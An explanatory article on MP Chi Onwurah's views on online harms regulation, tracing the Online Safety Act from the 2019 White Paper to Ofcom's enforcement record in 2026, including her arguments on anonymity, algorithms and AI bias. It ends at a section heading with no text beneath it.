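# Chi Onwurah on online harms regulation, from opposition to the Online Safety Act

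## What was the government proposing, and what was Onwurah's role?

Chi Onwurah is a British Labour politician and chartered engineer who has represented a Newcastle constituency in the House of Commons since 2010. In 2020 and 2021 she spoke for Labour, then in opposition, on digital policy. The Conservative government was then preparing a law to make online companies accountable for their users' safety, and Parliament passed it in October 2023 as the Online Safety Act ("the Act"). Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, where Onwurah once worked, enforces it. She has chaired the Commons committee on science and technology since September 2024, and in that role she has argued that the Act deals inadequately with AI and with algorithmic amplification, the wider spread of posts that a platform's software promotes.

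How far that argument continues what she said in opposition depends partly on timing, because the plan changed a good deal between 2019 and 2023 and she held the digital brief for less than half of that time.

### The White Paper of April 2019

The UK government first set out its plan for online safety in the *Online Harms White Paper* (2019), a statement of policy published ahead of legislation. The plan centred on a duty of care, a legal obligation on companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. The duty would also cover some people who had never used the service, such as someone whose intimate images others were sharing on it.

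An independent regulator would write codes of practice describing the systems, staffing and technology that a company needed. A company could depart from a code if it showed the regulator that its own method would work at least as well. The duty would apply even where no code existed, so a company would have to assess and respond to the risks of new technology without waiting for specific rules. The regulator could demand annual reports and explanations of how a company's algorithms worked, and it could impose large fines. Ministers were still consulting on whether it should also be able to hold senior managers personally liable or block a service.

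The harms in scope included crimes with a clear legal definition, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse; harms with "a less clear definition", such as cyberbullying, disinformation and the advocacy of self-harm; and legal material that children should not see, such as pornography. Much of the trouble that followed came from the second group, because it included legal but harmful content, which breaks no law but may hurt people, as much health misinformation does. Ministers promised lighter requirements for such material than for crimes. They also promised that the regulator would not police truth and accuracy online, which was hard to reconcile with including disinformation.

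The UK government's 2017 internet safety strategy relied on voluntary cooperation, but by 2019 the government had concluded that this had not protected people adequately or consistently. Only a fairly small group of large companies had taken part, although harm occurred across many sites. Standards varied between platforms, users found the terms and conditions hard to follow, and outsiders could see little of how companies enforced them. Nobody could hold a company to account when it failed to act on a breach of its own rules.

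The Online Harms White Paper supported this with survey figures: 70% of Britons thought social media companies did too little to prevent illegal or unethical behaviour, and only 41% of those who answered an earlier consultation thought the companies took their reports seriously. The second figure is weak evidence, since people who answer a government consultation on internet safety are hardly representative of users. A comparison by Ofcom is more telling. An ITV programme watched live had to meet the full broadcasting code, the same programme on a catch-up service had to meet fewer rules, and on a video-sharing site it faced no broadcasting-style regulation.

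Onwurah did not dispute the government's diagnosis of the problem. In *Weak, overdue, ineffective* (2020), a press statement on her website, she counted 13 voluntary codes of practice for technology companies over the previous decade and said that none had achieved child safety online. She disagreed with ministers over pace, powers and the choice of regulator.

### From White Paper to Act

The consultation on the White Paper ran from April to July 2019 and drew more than 2,400 responses. Ministers replied in two stages, beginning with the UK government's *Online Harms White Paper – Initial consultation response* (2020), published on 12 February. They said they were "minded to" make Ofcom the regulator because it had experience of large and contentious remits, already dealt with many of the companies concerned, and could start sooner than a new body.

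The government also made concessions on free speech. Companies would have to remove illegal content quickly and protect children from harmful material, but the law would not force them to take down specific pieces of legal content. For adults, each company would decide what legal material it allowed, publish its rules and enforce them consistently. The government's retreat on legal but harmful content had therefore begun almost three years before late 2022, when most accounts place it.

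The timetable slipped repeatedly. On 13 February 2020 the minister Matt Warman told the Commons that the full response would arrive by the spring and that legislation would follow in the same parliamentary session. He ruled out showing MPs a draft for scrutiny first, saying it would take too long. The exchange is in *Online Harms Legislation* (2020) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record of debates. The full response came in December 2020, and in May 2021 the government did publish a draft Bill for scrutiny. The Online Safety Bill ("the Bill") entered Parliament in 2022 and became law on 26 October 2023.

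The Bill originally covered illegal content, content harmful to children and content harmful to adults, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's account of the safety duties. On 28 November 2022, ministers announced that they would remove the duties on legal content harmful to adults. The UK government's press release, *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, explains that these duties might have encouraged companies to remove legitimate posts to avoid penalties, and might have let a future government influence how companies handled legal speech.

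The Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation that analysed the Bill, called the belief that platforms would have to take down legal content "completely unfounded". This is a correct reading of the text, but it does not fully answer the ministers, who were concerned about an incentive rather than a requirement. A company facing heavy fines may well delete more than the law requires. It is impossible to know whether many would have done so, because the duties never took effect. The provisions removed from the Bill were narrower than the public argument suggested, but still substantial: the safety duty itself, the duty to assess risks to adults, and the duty to publish a summary of that assessment.

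Ministers replaced them with what they called a "triple shield". Companies must remove illegal content, take down material that their own terms of service prohibit, and give adults tools to avoid certain kinds of legal content. The UK government used health disinformation to illustrate the second duty, saying that a platform whose terms forbid it has to act against it. But platforms can set whatever terms they like, so a platform that removes this rule no longer has that duty.

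### What the Act requires

The Act replaced the original single duty of care with several duties. Its *Explanatory Notes* have a heading for "duties of care", with separate entries for illegal content and the protection of children.

The duties on illegal content apply to search engines and any service where users post material or interact with one another. A provider must assess the risk that people will use its service for crime, design the service to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content when it appears. For priority offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud, it must act without waiting for complaints. These duties have applied since March 2025.

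Services that children are likely to use have further obligations. The UK government's *Online Safety Act* explainer divides the material into two tiers. Providers must prevent children of any age from seeing pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also keep children's access to bullying, hateful content, serious violence and dangerous stunts appropriate to their age. These child safety rules took effect in summer 2025.

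Under both sets of duties, providers must assess how their algorithms affect users' exposure to illegal content and children's exposure to harmful content, and then manage the risks they find. The Act contains no equivalent safety duty for legal content that reaches adults. It covers misinformation that is illegal or harmful to children, and the largest platforms must also remove some misinformation if their own terms prohibit it. The optional tools for adults cover content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, as well as abusive and hateful content, so they do little about false medical claims.

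Those tools are among the extra duties for the biggest platforms, which the *Online Safety Act 2023* calls Category 1 services. A platform is in Category 1 if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users and a recommender algorithm, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees. The threshold drops to 7 million if the platform also lets people share other users' content. Category 1 platforms must also protect journalism and content of democratic importance, so some of the extra duties limit what they can remove. The Act has separate categories, with fewer extra duties, for large search services and for platforms with direct messaging.

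Ofcom did not publish its *Register of categorised services* until 10 July 2026, after a legal challenge by the foundation behind Wikipedia. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Category 1 list includes Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The firm adds that the duties to offer adults those tools will not apply until Ofcom completes the relevant codes and guidance, which it has given itself until mid-2027 to do. One part of the triple shield was therefore still not in force more than three and a half years after ministers announced it.

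Ofcom writes the codes of practice, which describe measures companies can take to comply, and must consult on them before they go to Parliament. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In extreme cases it can ask a court to cut off a site's payments, advertising or UK access. It does not resolve individual complaints. In *The Online Safety Act*, John Woodhouse (2026) of the House of Commons Library expects full implementation by mid-2027.

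### Onwurah's posts

When the White Paper appeared, Onwurah was shadow minister for industrial strategy, science and innovation. A shadow minister is an opposition MP who follows and responds to a particular part of the government's work. Online harms were outside her brief. Liam Byrne held Labour's digital economy brief from July 2017 to April 2020, according to *Liam Byrne* on TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks MPs' careers.

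The records disagree about when she took over, but she was evidently doing the job by February 2020, about two months before the formal lists show her in it. Her own press statement that month describes her as shadow digital minister, and she spoke for Labour in the Commons on the initial response. TheyWorkForYou's *Chi Onwurah* has her joining the digital, culture, media and sport team on 10 April 2020, the day Byrne's post ended. *Chi Onwurah MP*, a biography from the business network The Industry Forum, reconciles the two accounts by stating that she became shadow digital minister in February and also kept her industrial strategy post until April.

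Onwurah did not always answer for Labour. Parallel Parliament's *Online Harms Consultation* (2020) records that Jo Stevens, who led the shadow team, gave the party's reply when the culture secretary presented the full response on 15 December 2020. Labour's position that day therefore does not necessarily reflect Onwurah's own views.

Onwurah's time on the brief ended with a reshuffle on 29 November 2021. Her new title, shadow minister for science, research and digital, was misleading because the role did not cover online safety. Computer Weekly reported in *Labour reshuffle expands shadow ministerial team on digital, technology and innovation policy* that she gave up all the parts of her brief that fell under the culture department. Alex Davies-Jones took online safety and Chris Elmore took data and digital infrastructure.

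| Date | Step towards the Act | Onwurah's post |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | White Paper | Shadow minister for industrial strategy, science and innovation |
| February 2020 | Initial response, favouring Ofcom | The same, and shadow digital minister |
| December 2020 | Full response | Shadow minister for digital, science and technology |
| May 2021 | Draft Bill | Shadow minister for digital, science and technology |
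| 2022 | Bill enters Parliament; ministers drop the adult duties in November | Shadow science minister, without online safety |
| October 2023 | Act becomes law | Shadow minister for science, research and innovation |
| March to July 2025 | Main duties take effect | Chair of the Commons committee |

She had therefore left the brief before the Bill reached Parliament, and had no formal responsibility for Labour's response when ministers dropped the adult duties. Most of what she said as digital spokesperson concerned a plan that gave companies some responsibility for legal content harmful to adults, while the Act she now criticises gives them much less.

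Onwurah drew on her experience as an engineer and at Ofcom in her arguments. In the February 2020 debate, she told MPs she was proud to have "helped build out the internet" as an engineer, but said it needed regulation. That made it harder to dismiss her as hostile to technology. She also said she liked Ofcom, having worked there, but asked how it would handle another large task on top of the BBC and the post. In another debate that year, she declared her six years as Ofcom's head of technology as an interest (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Audiovisual Media Services (Amendment) (Eu Exit) Regulations 2020 Debate*, 2020). She held the job from 2004 to 2010 and worked on telecommunications, including broadband and technical standards, according to *Chi Onwurah MP*, a profile by CSaP, a science policy centre at Cambridge. This experience gives her some authority on what the regulator can handle,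 but rather less on how to judge harmful content, which was not part of her work there.

Labour won the July 2024 general election, and in September Onwurah became chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee ("the committee"). This cross-party group of MPs takes evidence, examines policy and publishes reports, including one in 2025 on misinformation and algorithms, but it cannot make law. As chair she no longer speaks for Labour, and the ministers she questions now come from her own party.

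The committee's formal position has since weakened. In 2026 the government closed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose secretary of state had dealt with Ofcom over implementing the Act. It was replaced by a wider department for business, innovation, science and trade, which answers mainly to a different committee. That autumn Onwurah's committee became the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit shrank to one body, the Government Office for Science (Research Agenda, *Science committee to go back to its old remit*, 2026).

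## What did she want from the duty of care and the regulator?

On 12 February 2020, the day ministers said they were inclined to choose Ofcom as the regulator, Onwurah called their plan "weak, overdue and ineffective", though she accepted it was a very modest step in the right direction. In a statement on her website, she tested the plan against three cases: false claims about the coronavirus on TikTok; the suicide of 14-year-old Molly Russell, who had viewed posts about suicide on Instagram; and people who lost savings to fraudulent investments advertised on social media. She said the government had wasted years if the culture secretary could not explain how the plan would help in such cases.

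### Ofcom or a new regulator

She wanted a new independent regulator because most respondents to the White Paper consultation had asked for one, and because Ofcom would not investigate individual complaints, which left worried parents with no obvious place to turn. In the Commons the next day, she also raised Ofcom's existing workload.

Only the workload point is specific to Ofcom, since a new body with the same remit would also have turned complainants away. Onwurah also considered speed more important than the choice of regulator. She wrote that the "first priority" was to put the duty of care into law as soon as possible. Building a new regulator would probably have delayed that.

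In the same Commons exchange, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, she asked the minister, Matt Warman, what extra resources and enforcement powers Ofcom would have. He said it would get those "that it says are going to be the most effective", but did not commit to a budget or a list of sanctions. She noted that companies would handle complaints themselves, supposedly transparently, and asked how, but he did not answer. He promised that the Parliament then sitting would enact the duty of care, as it eventually did, but warned against rushing through a half-formed law.

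Onwurah raised her doubts about a "risk-based" approach only in the written statement, so Warman did not address them. A risk-based regulator concentrates on the services and harms that look most dangerous instead of investigating everything. Onwurah asked whether that would be quick enough to save lives, and whether it could work when algorithms nudge a user towards extreme material a little at a time. The question about algorithms was fair, since no single post in such a sequence need look alarming. But a regulator with thousands of services to watch has to set priorities, and she did not suggest another way to do so. The government kept the approach. In October 2021, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to the House of Lords Communications Committee’s report* (2021) described the draft Bill as "risk-based regulation".

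She also asked what the plan would do about platforms based outside the UK. The question got little attention in 2020 but has proved very important.

### A digital bill of rights

In *Online Harms Debate* (2020), a Commons debate on 7 October, Onwurah said Labour wanted a digital bill of rights as well as the duty of care, and regulation built on stated principles. Ministers had not settled those principles, including whether anonymity was a right or a privilege, whether identity was a right, and, in her words, "How do we decide when legal online content becomes harmful?" She added that the law had to go further than platforms "simply policing their terms and conditions", and that people needed enforcement and redress.

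A bill of rights would set out what users can claim, including against the companies bound by the duty of care. At the time of her speeches, it was more a commitment than a developed policy, as Onwurah did not list the rights and Labour was still asking for ideas. In its "Our Digital Future" consultation, which ran from August to October 2020, the party asked what principles should govern life online, how to enforce them, and whether large companies and public bodies needed stricter rules on personal data. According to LabourList's *Where should Labour take digital policy?*, the party wanted principles that would last beyond the next election. Labour received more than 600 submissions, and its *Our Digital Future Report* presents the findings and some thoughts on possible next steps.

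She explained her reasoning on 20 April 2021, in evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Freedom of expression online* (2021) inquiry. Asked what obligations large platforms should have as the new public squares, she said Parliament should set them, because platforms left to choose their own would "mark their own homework". But she said Parliament first needed to know what it was protecting. Without Magna Carta or some other statement of rights, she asked, how would anyone know their rights when walking through Hyde Park? She argued that once people understood their digital rights, they could work out what platforms owed them.

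The right she developed furthest was control over personal data. When a peer suggested that tech companies were violating users' rights on a massive scale, she replied that the charge failed because nobody had defined those rights. She wanted people to be able to set their preferences once in an app, which would then share their health or financial data as instructed. She also mentioned data trusts, which would manage data for a group of people who had agreed on its use.

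Her argument works well for redress, since a user with no defined right has little basis for complaint when a platform removes a post or ignores abuse. It is less convincing as a claim that rights must be defined before duties are imposed. British law has long required employers to keep workplaces safe without waiting for a general bill of workers' rights. Her argument also conflicts with her position in February 2020, when she wanted the duty of care as soon as possible, because agreeing a bill of rights first would have taken years.

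Onwurah wanted faster action on anti-vaccine disinformation. In a second *Online Harms Debate*, on 19 November 2020, she asked the government to commit to emergency legislation against it. She said that recovery from the pandemic depended on a successful vaccine, yet videos under one TikTok hashtag calling vaccines dangerous had drawn almost 800,000 views, with hardly any warnings. The figure shows that the material was easy to find, but not how many viewers believed it. She did not say what the law would prohibit or whom it would punish, and ministers never introduced such a law. Most anti-vaccine claims were legal, so she was asking the government to regulate legal but harmful content a month after she had asked how anyone should define it.

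### Anonymity

She made her most detailed proposal in the *Online Anonymity* debate of 13 January 2021. She cited research published by the government's Commission for Countering Extremism that associated greater anonymity with more extremist language on Twitter and YouTube. This association does not prove that anonymity makes people extreme, because extremists have their own reasons to hide their names. She could also draw on her own experience, as she had never been able to find out who sent her the most violent abuse she received.

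She nevertheless opposed banning anonymity. Whistleblowers, victims of abuse, and children and members of minorities finding their voice all had good reasons to stay anonymous, and she thought a ban would probably be unworkable. She preferred to ask, "Anonymous to whom and for how long?" A person in a crowd is anonymous to the people around them, but the police can check the cameras later, a barman can ask for proof of age, and a mortgage applicant has to give a name.

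Her model was the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who their clients are, partly to prevent money laundering. It would work roughly like this:

1. A platform would have to make sure that it, or a specialist verification service, could establish who each user was.
2. A verification service could pass on only the minimum a platform needed, so the platform might never hold the identity documents.
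3. Other users would still see only a pseudonym, just as a bank's customers cannot look each other up.
4. Law enforcement could obtain the identity if it suspected wrongdoing, and the platform would warn users of this in advance.
5. A company that could not supply an identity when a court or the police required it might be liable.

Onwurah expected this to add friction and make some people think twice, not to end online abuse. She said she was not committed to one policy and wanted the government to consult on the options.

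The scheme works well for people who fear exposure to other users, but it does less for those who fear the authorities or a leak from the verification service. A civil servant who wants to expose misconduct may stay silent simply because a record somewhere links the account to a name. Onwurah's assurance that none of these policies would obstruct whistleblowers' privacy was therefore too strong.

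Ministers also opposed a ban. Baroness Barran had told the Lords in December 2020 that it would interfere with people's safety, privacy and freedom of expression, according to Parallel Parliament. The digital minister, Caroline Dinenage, told Onwurah in the January debate that companies would have to tackle illegal anonymous abuse, that Ofcom would be able to fine them up to 10% of global turnover, and that police could already obtain data identifying suspects. To support the last point, she said that in 96% of requests, investigators had named the person they were asking about as the suspect. That figure does not measure how often police find an anonymous abuser, which was Onwurah's concern.

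Onwurah asked whether it was fair to say that the planned law did not directly address anonymity but still could. Dinenage replied that broader protections would cover it, that she was "not taking anything off the table", and that the government would keep the matter under review.

By April, Onwurah was describing a milder proposal to the Lords, in which users who voluntarily shared their identity could choose to interact only with others who had done the same, and everyone could decide whether to see comments from anonymous accounts. This is close to the "twin-track system" of optional verified accounts in a post by the campaign group Clean Up the Internet. It would let whistleblowers stay anonymous, but abusers could also do so by declining to verify.

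### The free-speech objection

Robert Colvile, who ran the centre-right Centre for Policy Studies think tank and had co-written the Conservatives' 2019 manifesto, appeared at the same Lords session. He too opposed banning anonymity, though he mainly objected to the idea of legal but harmful content. He argued that speech offline is either lawful or unlawful, and that the government was clumsily inventing a middle category of "things that we would prefer people not to say". If Parliament thought something bad enough to suppress, he said, it should make it illegal.

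Colvile also worried that ministers would in effect hire technology companies as a private security force to do the suppressing, and punish them when they fell short. Companies anxious about regulators and their share price would remove more than they had to. Because moderation is expensive, heavy obligations would also favour large companies such as Facebook over newcomers. He would have punished platforms for repeatedly ignoring warnings rather than for individual posts, which is fairly close to a duty of care concerned with systems.

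Votes in the Commons delayed Onwurah, so she missed most of this and never replied to it point by point, but some of her evidence does address Colvile's argument. She wanted Parliament to set the obligations openly, including a duty to protect free speech. She also wanted platforms to make sure people heard different voices, because otherwise the strongest and loudest take over. A peer had just said that more than half of women keep their opinions off the internet for fear of attack. If so, leaving abuse alone also reduces speech, and Colvile said little about that loss when he described the risks.

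He had also warned that repressive governments would cite British rules to justify their own, but when pressed for an example he could only vaguely recall something about Turkey. Onwurah replied that Britain should not design its regulation around what other regimes might do.

She had no answer to where the line falls. Colvile's rule that Parliament either bans speech or leaves it alone is at least clear, while hers depended on rights that nobody had yet written down. His prediction about overcaution has since found some support in children's safety. *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, written evidence to the Lords by Irandoost and Parry, cites cases that BBC Verify found after the child safety duties took effect in July 2025. X had restricted footage of a speech in Parliament and a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although the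 video showed no bodies or graphic images. X lifted the restriction on the Gaza video once the BBC got in touch, and a few cases cannot show how common the problem is.

### One speech on the legislation

Onwurah left little on record about the legislation while Parliament was considering it. She still held the digital brief when the draft Bill appeared in May 2021, but Jo Stevens responded for Labour and backed criminal sanctions for senior executives (Stevens, 2021, *2021 Comments on the Draft Online Safety Bill*). Lucy Powell led for the party at the Bill's first main Commons debate (Powell, 2022, *Online Safety Bill*). In January 2023 another colleague, Griffith, called for an ombudsman to take individual complaints (Griffith, 2023, *Strengthening the Online Safety Bill is essential*). An ombudsman would have met Onwurah's objection of 2020, but there is no sign that she proposed one herself.

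She appears to have made only one speech on the legislation before it became law, on 13 January 2022, after she had given up the online safety brief. A joint committee of both Houses had examined the draft Bill, and in *Draft Online Safety Bill Report* (2022) Onwurah said she supported just about all of its recommendations, singling out the one on designing services to be safe. She called the Bill "a decade too late" and blamed Conservative governments that had left the internet to the market. She also wanted more emphasis on people's rights, so she still held the idea behind the digital bill of rights.

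### What Parliament enacted, and what Ofcom has done with it

Onwurah got a statutory regulator able to impose the maximum fine Dinenage had promised, and she got the duty of care, although Parliament divided it into several duties. Ministers also dealt with one of her three test cases by bringing paid-for scam adverts into the Bill, according to FE News' *The Online Safety Bill marks a milestone in the fight*. She did not get a newly created regulator or a digital bill of rights. The closest provision to a bill of rights requires companies to give particular regard to lawful free expression when they choose safety measures.

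Onwurah got almost nothing she wanted on complaints. The Act requires services to run their own complaints procedures, as ministers had planned in 2020, and provides no ombudsman to back them up. For most legal content that adults see, the main obligation on the largest platforms is to enforce their own terms, and she had said the law had to go further than that.

The Act's approach to identity verification is closer to her April 2021 position than to the bank model. Nobody has to verify their identity, but Category 1 platforms must offer adults the option to do so and a way to filter out users who have not. Ofcom's codes and guidance for these tools are also still pending.

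Her questions about Ofcom's capacity now have some answers. By December 2025 Ofcom had fined three services, according to the minister Kanishka Narayan's *Internet: Safety* (2025). In a letter to the Lords committee on 6 October 2026, Ofcom said it had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the amount due.

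Ofcom explained that much of its early enforcement had focused on small, risky sites, most of them overseas. Where a company has no assets in Britain, Ofcom may need a foreign court to recognise a British judgment, and some companies have arranged their affairs to prevent that. Ofcom also cannot ask a court to block a site merely for failing to pay. Onwurah raised this difficulty in February 2020, and again in the anonymity debate when she asked whether platforms with headquarters abroad could escape the rules.

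Some fines have gone unpaid, but the record also includes some compliance. A pornography provider brought in age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000 that September. X now has to account for how it handles reports of suspected hate and terror content, and Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) announced the first of its quarterly reports.

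Onwurah was a guest at the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's session *The work of Ofcom* (2026) on 20 October, where Ofcom's leaders appeared. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, said the regulator had 450 people working on online safety but "will need more resources", particularly to enforce the coming ban on social media for under-16s. He acknowledged a perception that Ofcom was slow and legalistic, and said writing codes had taken a year and a half.

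Ministers have changed their tone too. In April, Narayan (2026) described Ofcom's powers under the Act as "strong and extensive" in *Ofcom*. By September, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, had admitted to "a problem" with the regulator's ability to enforce the rules (Koopman, 2026, *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules*). Ofcom has since suggested changes to the law, including a power to seek a blocking order over an unpaid fine and a lower threshold for urgent orders.

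Some of those who shaped the Act think its powers are adequate but Ofcom is too timid in using them. Sir Jeremy Wright, culture secretary when the White Paper appeared, told the Lords committee in November 2026 that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the duty of care approach, said Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act names explicitly, such as age checks. The committee's chair cited Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the child safety duties began. Wright said in Ofcom's defence that harms might be multiplying as fast as it dealt with them, and Woods thought it too early to judge.

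Damian Collins, a former minister for the Bill, complained at the same hearing that Ofcom did not accept that platforms had to search for illegal content. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) reports that two weeks later the government laid before Parliament new Ofcom codes recommending that relevant services use technology to detect child abuse images and terrorist material. The codes partly address his complaint, but Ofcom will not consult on extending such technology to a wider range of harms until spring 2027.

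The new regulator Onwurah wanted probably would not have done better. It would have faced the same overseas companies and legal thresholds, and would probably have started later. It might have been bolder without the habits of broadcasting and telecoms regulation, but that is a guess.

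## What did she say about algorithms and AI before the Act?

Onwurah raised algorithms and AI on 8 April 2019, when Jeremy Wright, then culture secretary, presented the UK government's newly published White Paper to the Commons. Online harms were still outside her brief. She told Wright that the harms the paper covered had been obvious for five or even ten years, and that it did "nothing to address" the growing harms from algorithms, AI, the internet of things and data dominance. The internet of things is everyday objects with a network connection, such as doorbells. Data dominance is the power that a few companies gain by holding far more personal data than anyone else.

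Ministers had said that other departments and consultations would deal with these matters. Onwurah replied that the harms were all connected, and asked for one evidence-based review of digital rights and responsibilities across government. A large platform illustrates her reasoning. Its data improves its algorithms, better algorithms keep people on the site, and their activity produces more data. A safety regulator and a competition authority that each study one part of this cycle may miss how the parts reinforce each other.

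Onwurah described the precedent she had in mind in a debate the following year. Labour reviewed the whole communications sector in 2002, which led to a new Communications Act and Ofcom, under a framework meant to last ten years. No review followed in 2012, and she called it perhaps "the most important review we never had". But a new review on that scale would have delayed a law she already thought was late.

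Wright told her she was "completely wrong". He argued that a law listing known harms will always lag behind new ones, and that a duty of care avoids this by obliging companies to "scan the horizon". A company that foresaw a harm and did nothing would have to answer for it. On this view, the law did not need specific provisions on algorithms, because a company whose algorithm caused foreseeable harm would already be in breach of its duty.

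Wright explained the idea further when other MPs questioned him about the UK government's statement. He said companies could no longer defend themselves by saying they had met "this rule or that rule", and would have to show that they were doing all they reasonably could. The White Paper's list of harms was not exhaustive. When a Conservative MP asked about deepfakes, fabricated media that convincingly imitate real people, Wright said the duty would push platforms to develop ways of detecting them.

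This was a good answer on algorithms and AI, but only for the platforms the plan covered. It did little to address the internet of things or data dominance, because the duty applied to companies that let people share content or interact online. Wright had just told Labour's Tom Watson that competition would be "dealt with elsewhere", and Onwurah objected to handling these issues separately.

Her word "nothing" was still too strong. The UK government warned in the White Paper that algorithms could trap people in "echo chambers" where they never saw a false story rebutted. It proposed that the regulator could demand explanations of algorithms and make companies report both known and emerging harms. But these powers were mostly for gathering information. Ministers did not say what a company would have to change about an algorithm once the regulator understood it.

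### From extreme content to biased data

Ten months later, in a February 2020 debate recorded on Parallel Parliament, Onwurah complained that the plan still did not address algorithms, facial recognition or AI, and asked why. She also mentioned the recent hacking of a Ring smart doorbell, which had put children at risk. Matt Warman, the minister, answered the point about doorbells by promising a separate law on the security of connected devices. He did not explain why the plan left out algorithms, facial recognition and AI.

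Warman came closer to it in replies to other MPs. In the full debate, published by Parallel Parliament (2020), he called the duty of care "wide-ranging" and promised that Ofcom's codes would be as future-proof as possible. Wright had wanted companies to anticipate new harms, whereas Warman gave more of that job to Ofcom. That is a weaker safeguard, because a regulator has to notice a new harm, consult on it and rewrite a code before companies must follow the new version.

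Onwurah made the complaint more specific that week with a question on her website about algorithms that nudge people towards extreme content in small steps. In October 2020 she argued that platforms had a financial reason to build such algorithms. They earn their money from advertising, which depends on "eyeballs", so they gain by showing people whatever keeps them watching. She said the algorithms therefore showed people more and more extreme content, and that this drove radicalisation and self-harm. As Google and Facebook controlled the online advertising market, she asked what ministers would do about the business model, and whether they would give competition and advertising regulators the powers to deal with it.

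The evidence supports part of this. The journal article *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* reports that existing research seems to support the idea that recommender systems can amplify extreme material. It also cites the British government, in 2019, among the policymakers worried about this. But whether seeing more extreme content makes people more extreme is a separate question, and Onwurah presented both steps as settled.

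Outsiders struggle to settle the question partly because the companies hold the records. Onwurah told MPs that, nearly three years after Molly Russell's death, her family had received only limited access to her data and had been unable to see the algorithms, or all the content that Onwurah said had helped facilitate Molly's suicide. She asked the minister to change this. The request was narrower than her demand for a review and probably more useful, because without such records neither a family nor a regulator can establish what a platform recommended to a child, or why.

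By April 2021 she was also making a different complaint, telling the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that algorithms "industrialise bias". She said the bias came from designers who did not represent society and from training data (the examples a system learns from) that tended to favour men and count against minorities. She gave facial recognition as an example. She also recalled a visit to Google or Facebook (she could not remember which) where almost all the canteen staff were from ethnic minorities and an engineering meeting had no diversity at all.

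Her worries about extremism and bias need different remedies. A platform could stop promoting extremist videos and still give women's posts less reach than men's. Onwurah treated both as failures of design, and told the peers that technology could do "just about anything that we want it to do". She suggested:

- designing for equality from the start, which she wanted engineers to treat as a principle
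- changing the algorithms that led people to more extreme views, so that they offered a greater diversity of views
- her voluntary identity scheme, which she expected to soften pile-ins, where a crowd attacks one person

She also wanted to change the market. Asked what the Digital Markets Unit, a new competition body, should tackle first, she chose digital advertising, because it was the business model of nearly every large platform and was regulated inconsistently. She said the unit had plenty of recommendations but no power to enforce them. Her next priority was interoperability, which would let people on one service interact with people on another. This would weaken the network effect, by which people stay on a platform because the people they know are there.

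Robert Colvile, the think-tank director who gave evidence alongside her, accepted that algorithms can point people in bad directions. He also said Facebook had deliberately made posting and sharing easier to increase engagement, which supports her account of the incentives. But he was reluctant to let the state prescribe design, and suggested that at some point "the problem is the people, not the technology".

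He agreed with her about interoperability but doubted that any remedy would have more than a marginal effect on companies that had grown by offering good products. He also pointed out that data protection law stopped people from taking their network of friends to a rival site, because the friends had privacy rights too. Onwurah wanted both stronger rights over personal data and easier switching, but did not explain how to reconcile them.

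### What she meant by AI

Onwurah used "AI" and "algorithms" for much the same things in these remarks. She was talking about software that ranks and recommends posts or recognises faces, and about the biased data such systems learn from. These systems sort or identify existing material.

Onwurah's early warnings were right that AI needed attention, but they did not predict chatbots. Generative AI, which produces new material, was not yet the issue, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, a year after she gave up the online safety brief. The 2019 exchange about deepfakes shows that MPs had begun to think about synthetic media, but another MP raised the subject.

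### Did Parliament keep the duty Wright described?

Wright had described one general duty with an open list of harms. The *Online Safety Act 2023* replaced it with separate safety duties that cover only illegal content and content harmful to children. The UK Government's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), published while Onwurah still held the brief, already used the plural "duties of care", although it also contained the safety duty for adults that ministers later dropped.

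Section 1 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* still gives the new framework the broad purpose of making services safer, and Ofcom's *Annex 2 legal framework* explains that the duties aim, among other things, to make services "safe by design". This general language describes the purpose of the specific duties, but does not oblige a company to deal with harms that those duties leave out.

The Act does require companies to look ahead within its two areas. Suppose a social media platform used by children wants to change its recommender algorithm. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023* it has to take these steps:

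1. Before making a significant change, it must assess how the change would affect the risks from illegal content and, for children, from harmful content.
2. The assessment must take account of its algorithms, of how easily, quickly and widely content can spread, and of how its business model raises or lowers the risk.
3. It must take proportionate measures against the risks it finds, including in the design of its algorithms where that is proportionate. Its size and capacity help to determine what counts as proportionate.
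4. If it finds material that is harmful to children but missing from the Act's lists, it must tell Ofcom what kind of material it is and how common it is. It must also manage the risk to children.

This answers some of Onwurah's objections better than the White Paper did. The duties explicitly mention algorithms and require companies to consider whether their business models add to the danger, as she had argued advertising did.

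The provision on unlisted material comes closest to Wright's idea of scanning the horizon, but a company has to protect children only from the unlisted kinds of content that its own latest assessment identified. If the company overlooks a new kind of harmful content, it has no duty to protect children from it, unless Ofcom can show that the assessment was not "suitable and sufficient", as the Act requires.

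If the new algorithm gradually led adults to more extreme but lawful videos, the safety duties would not require the platform to assess or reduce that risk, even if its own engineers had predicted it. Under the duty Wright described in 2019, the company would have been accountable for ignoring their warning. The safety duties also do not require a platform to check whether its ranking system gives women or minorities a smaller audience, though it must consider whether harmful content particularly affects certain groups of children.

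Wright's reply was therefore a reasonable defence of the White Paper, but it does not describe the Act that followed. Onwurah's criticism fits the Act better than the White Paper.

### The argument in November 2026

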